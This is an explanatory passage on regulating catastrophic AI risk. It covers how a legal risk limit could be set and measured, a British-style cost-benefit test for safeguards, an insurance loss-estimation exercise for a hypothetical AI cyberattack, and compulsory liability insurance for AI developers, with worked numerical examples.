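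Suppose a legislature limits the chance of a disaster with more than 50 victims to one in 10,000 per year for each AI model. If companies offer 50 such models, the combined chance can be as high as one in 200 per year, so the legislature must decide whether the limit applies to a model or the whole industry. Suppose also that a developer's analysts report that they are 90 per cent sure the true figure for their model lies between one in a million and one in 1,000. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the middle estimate is about one in 30,000, which meets the limit. The average is about one in 3,500, which exceeds it, because the small chance of a very high risk pulls the average up. Whether the middle estimate, the average or the upper end must meet the limit is a choice about who bears the consequences of the uncertainty.

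Behrens and Özcan describe an alternative to a fixed limit, used in Britain, where nuclear operators must show that any further reduction in risk would cost disproportionately more than it is worth. An AI developer could do the same for each safeguard it declines to add. It would still have to estimate how much each safeguard reduces risk, but not the total risk, which is harder to estimate.

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes a way to quantify AI risks without first agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. Since 2002 the U.S. federal government has shared the cost of large terrorist attacks with insurers, and it requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. Carpenter wants a similar exercise for the most severe AI risks.

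In such an exercise, officials might specify an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a large cloud computing provider for three days. Insurers would search their policies for customers who depend on that provider. If there are 20,000 and the average claim is $150,000, the insured loss is $3 billion. This estimate is much firmer than a forecaster's guess because it is based on real contracts. However, it covers only the damage if the attack happens, so the government would still need another source for the probability.

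In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Gabriel Weil proposes making liability insurance compulsory for AI developers, because insurers have to judge probability to set a price and would put their own money behind their assessments. An insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk and customers if it overestimates it. If an insurer charges $30 million a year for $1 billion of cover and keeps a third for expenses and profit, it expects to pay out an average of $20 million a year, equivalent to a 2 per cent yearly chance of a full claim.

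Insurers have a financial reason to estimate potential losses, but only up to the policy's limit. An insurer that has sold $1 billion of cover pays $1 billion whether the disaster costs $2 billion or $2 trillion.
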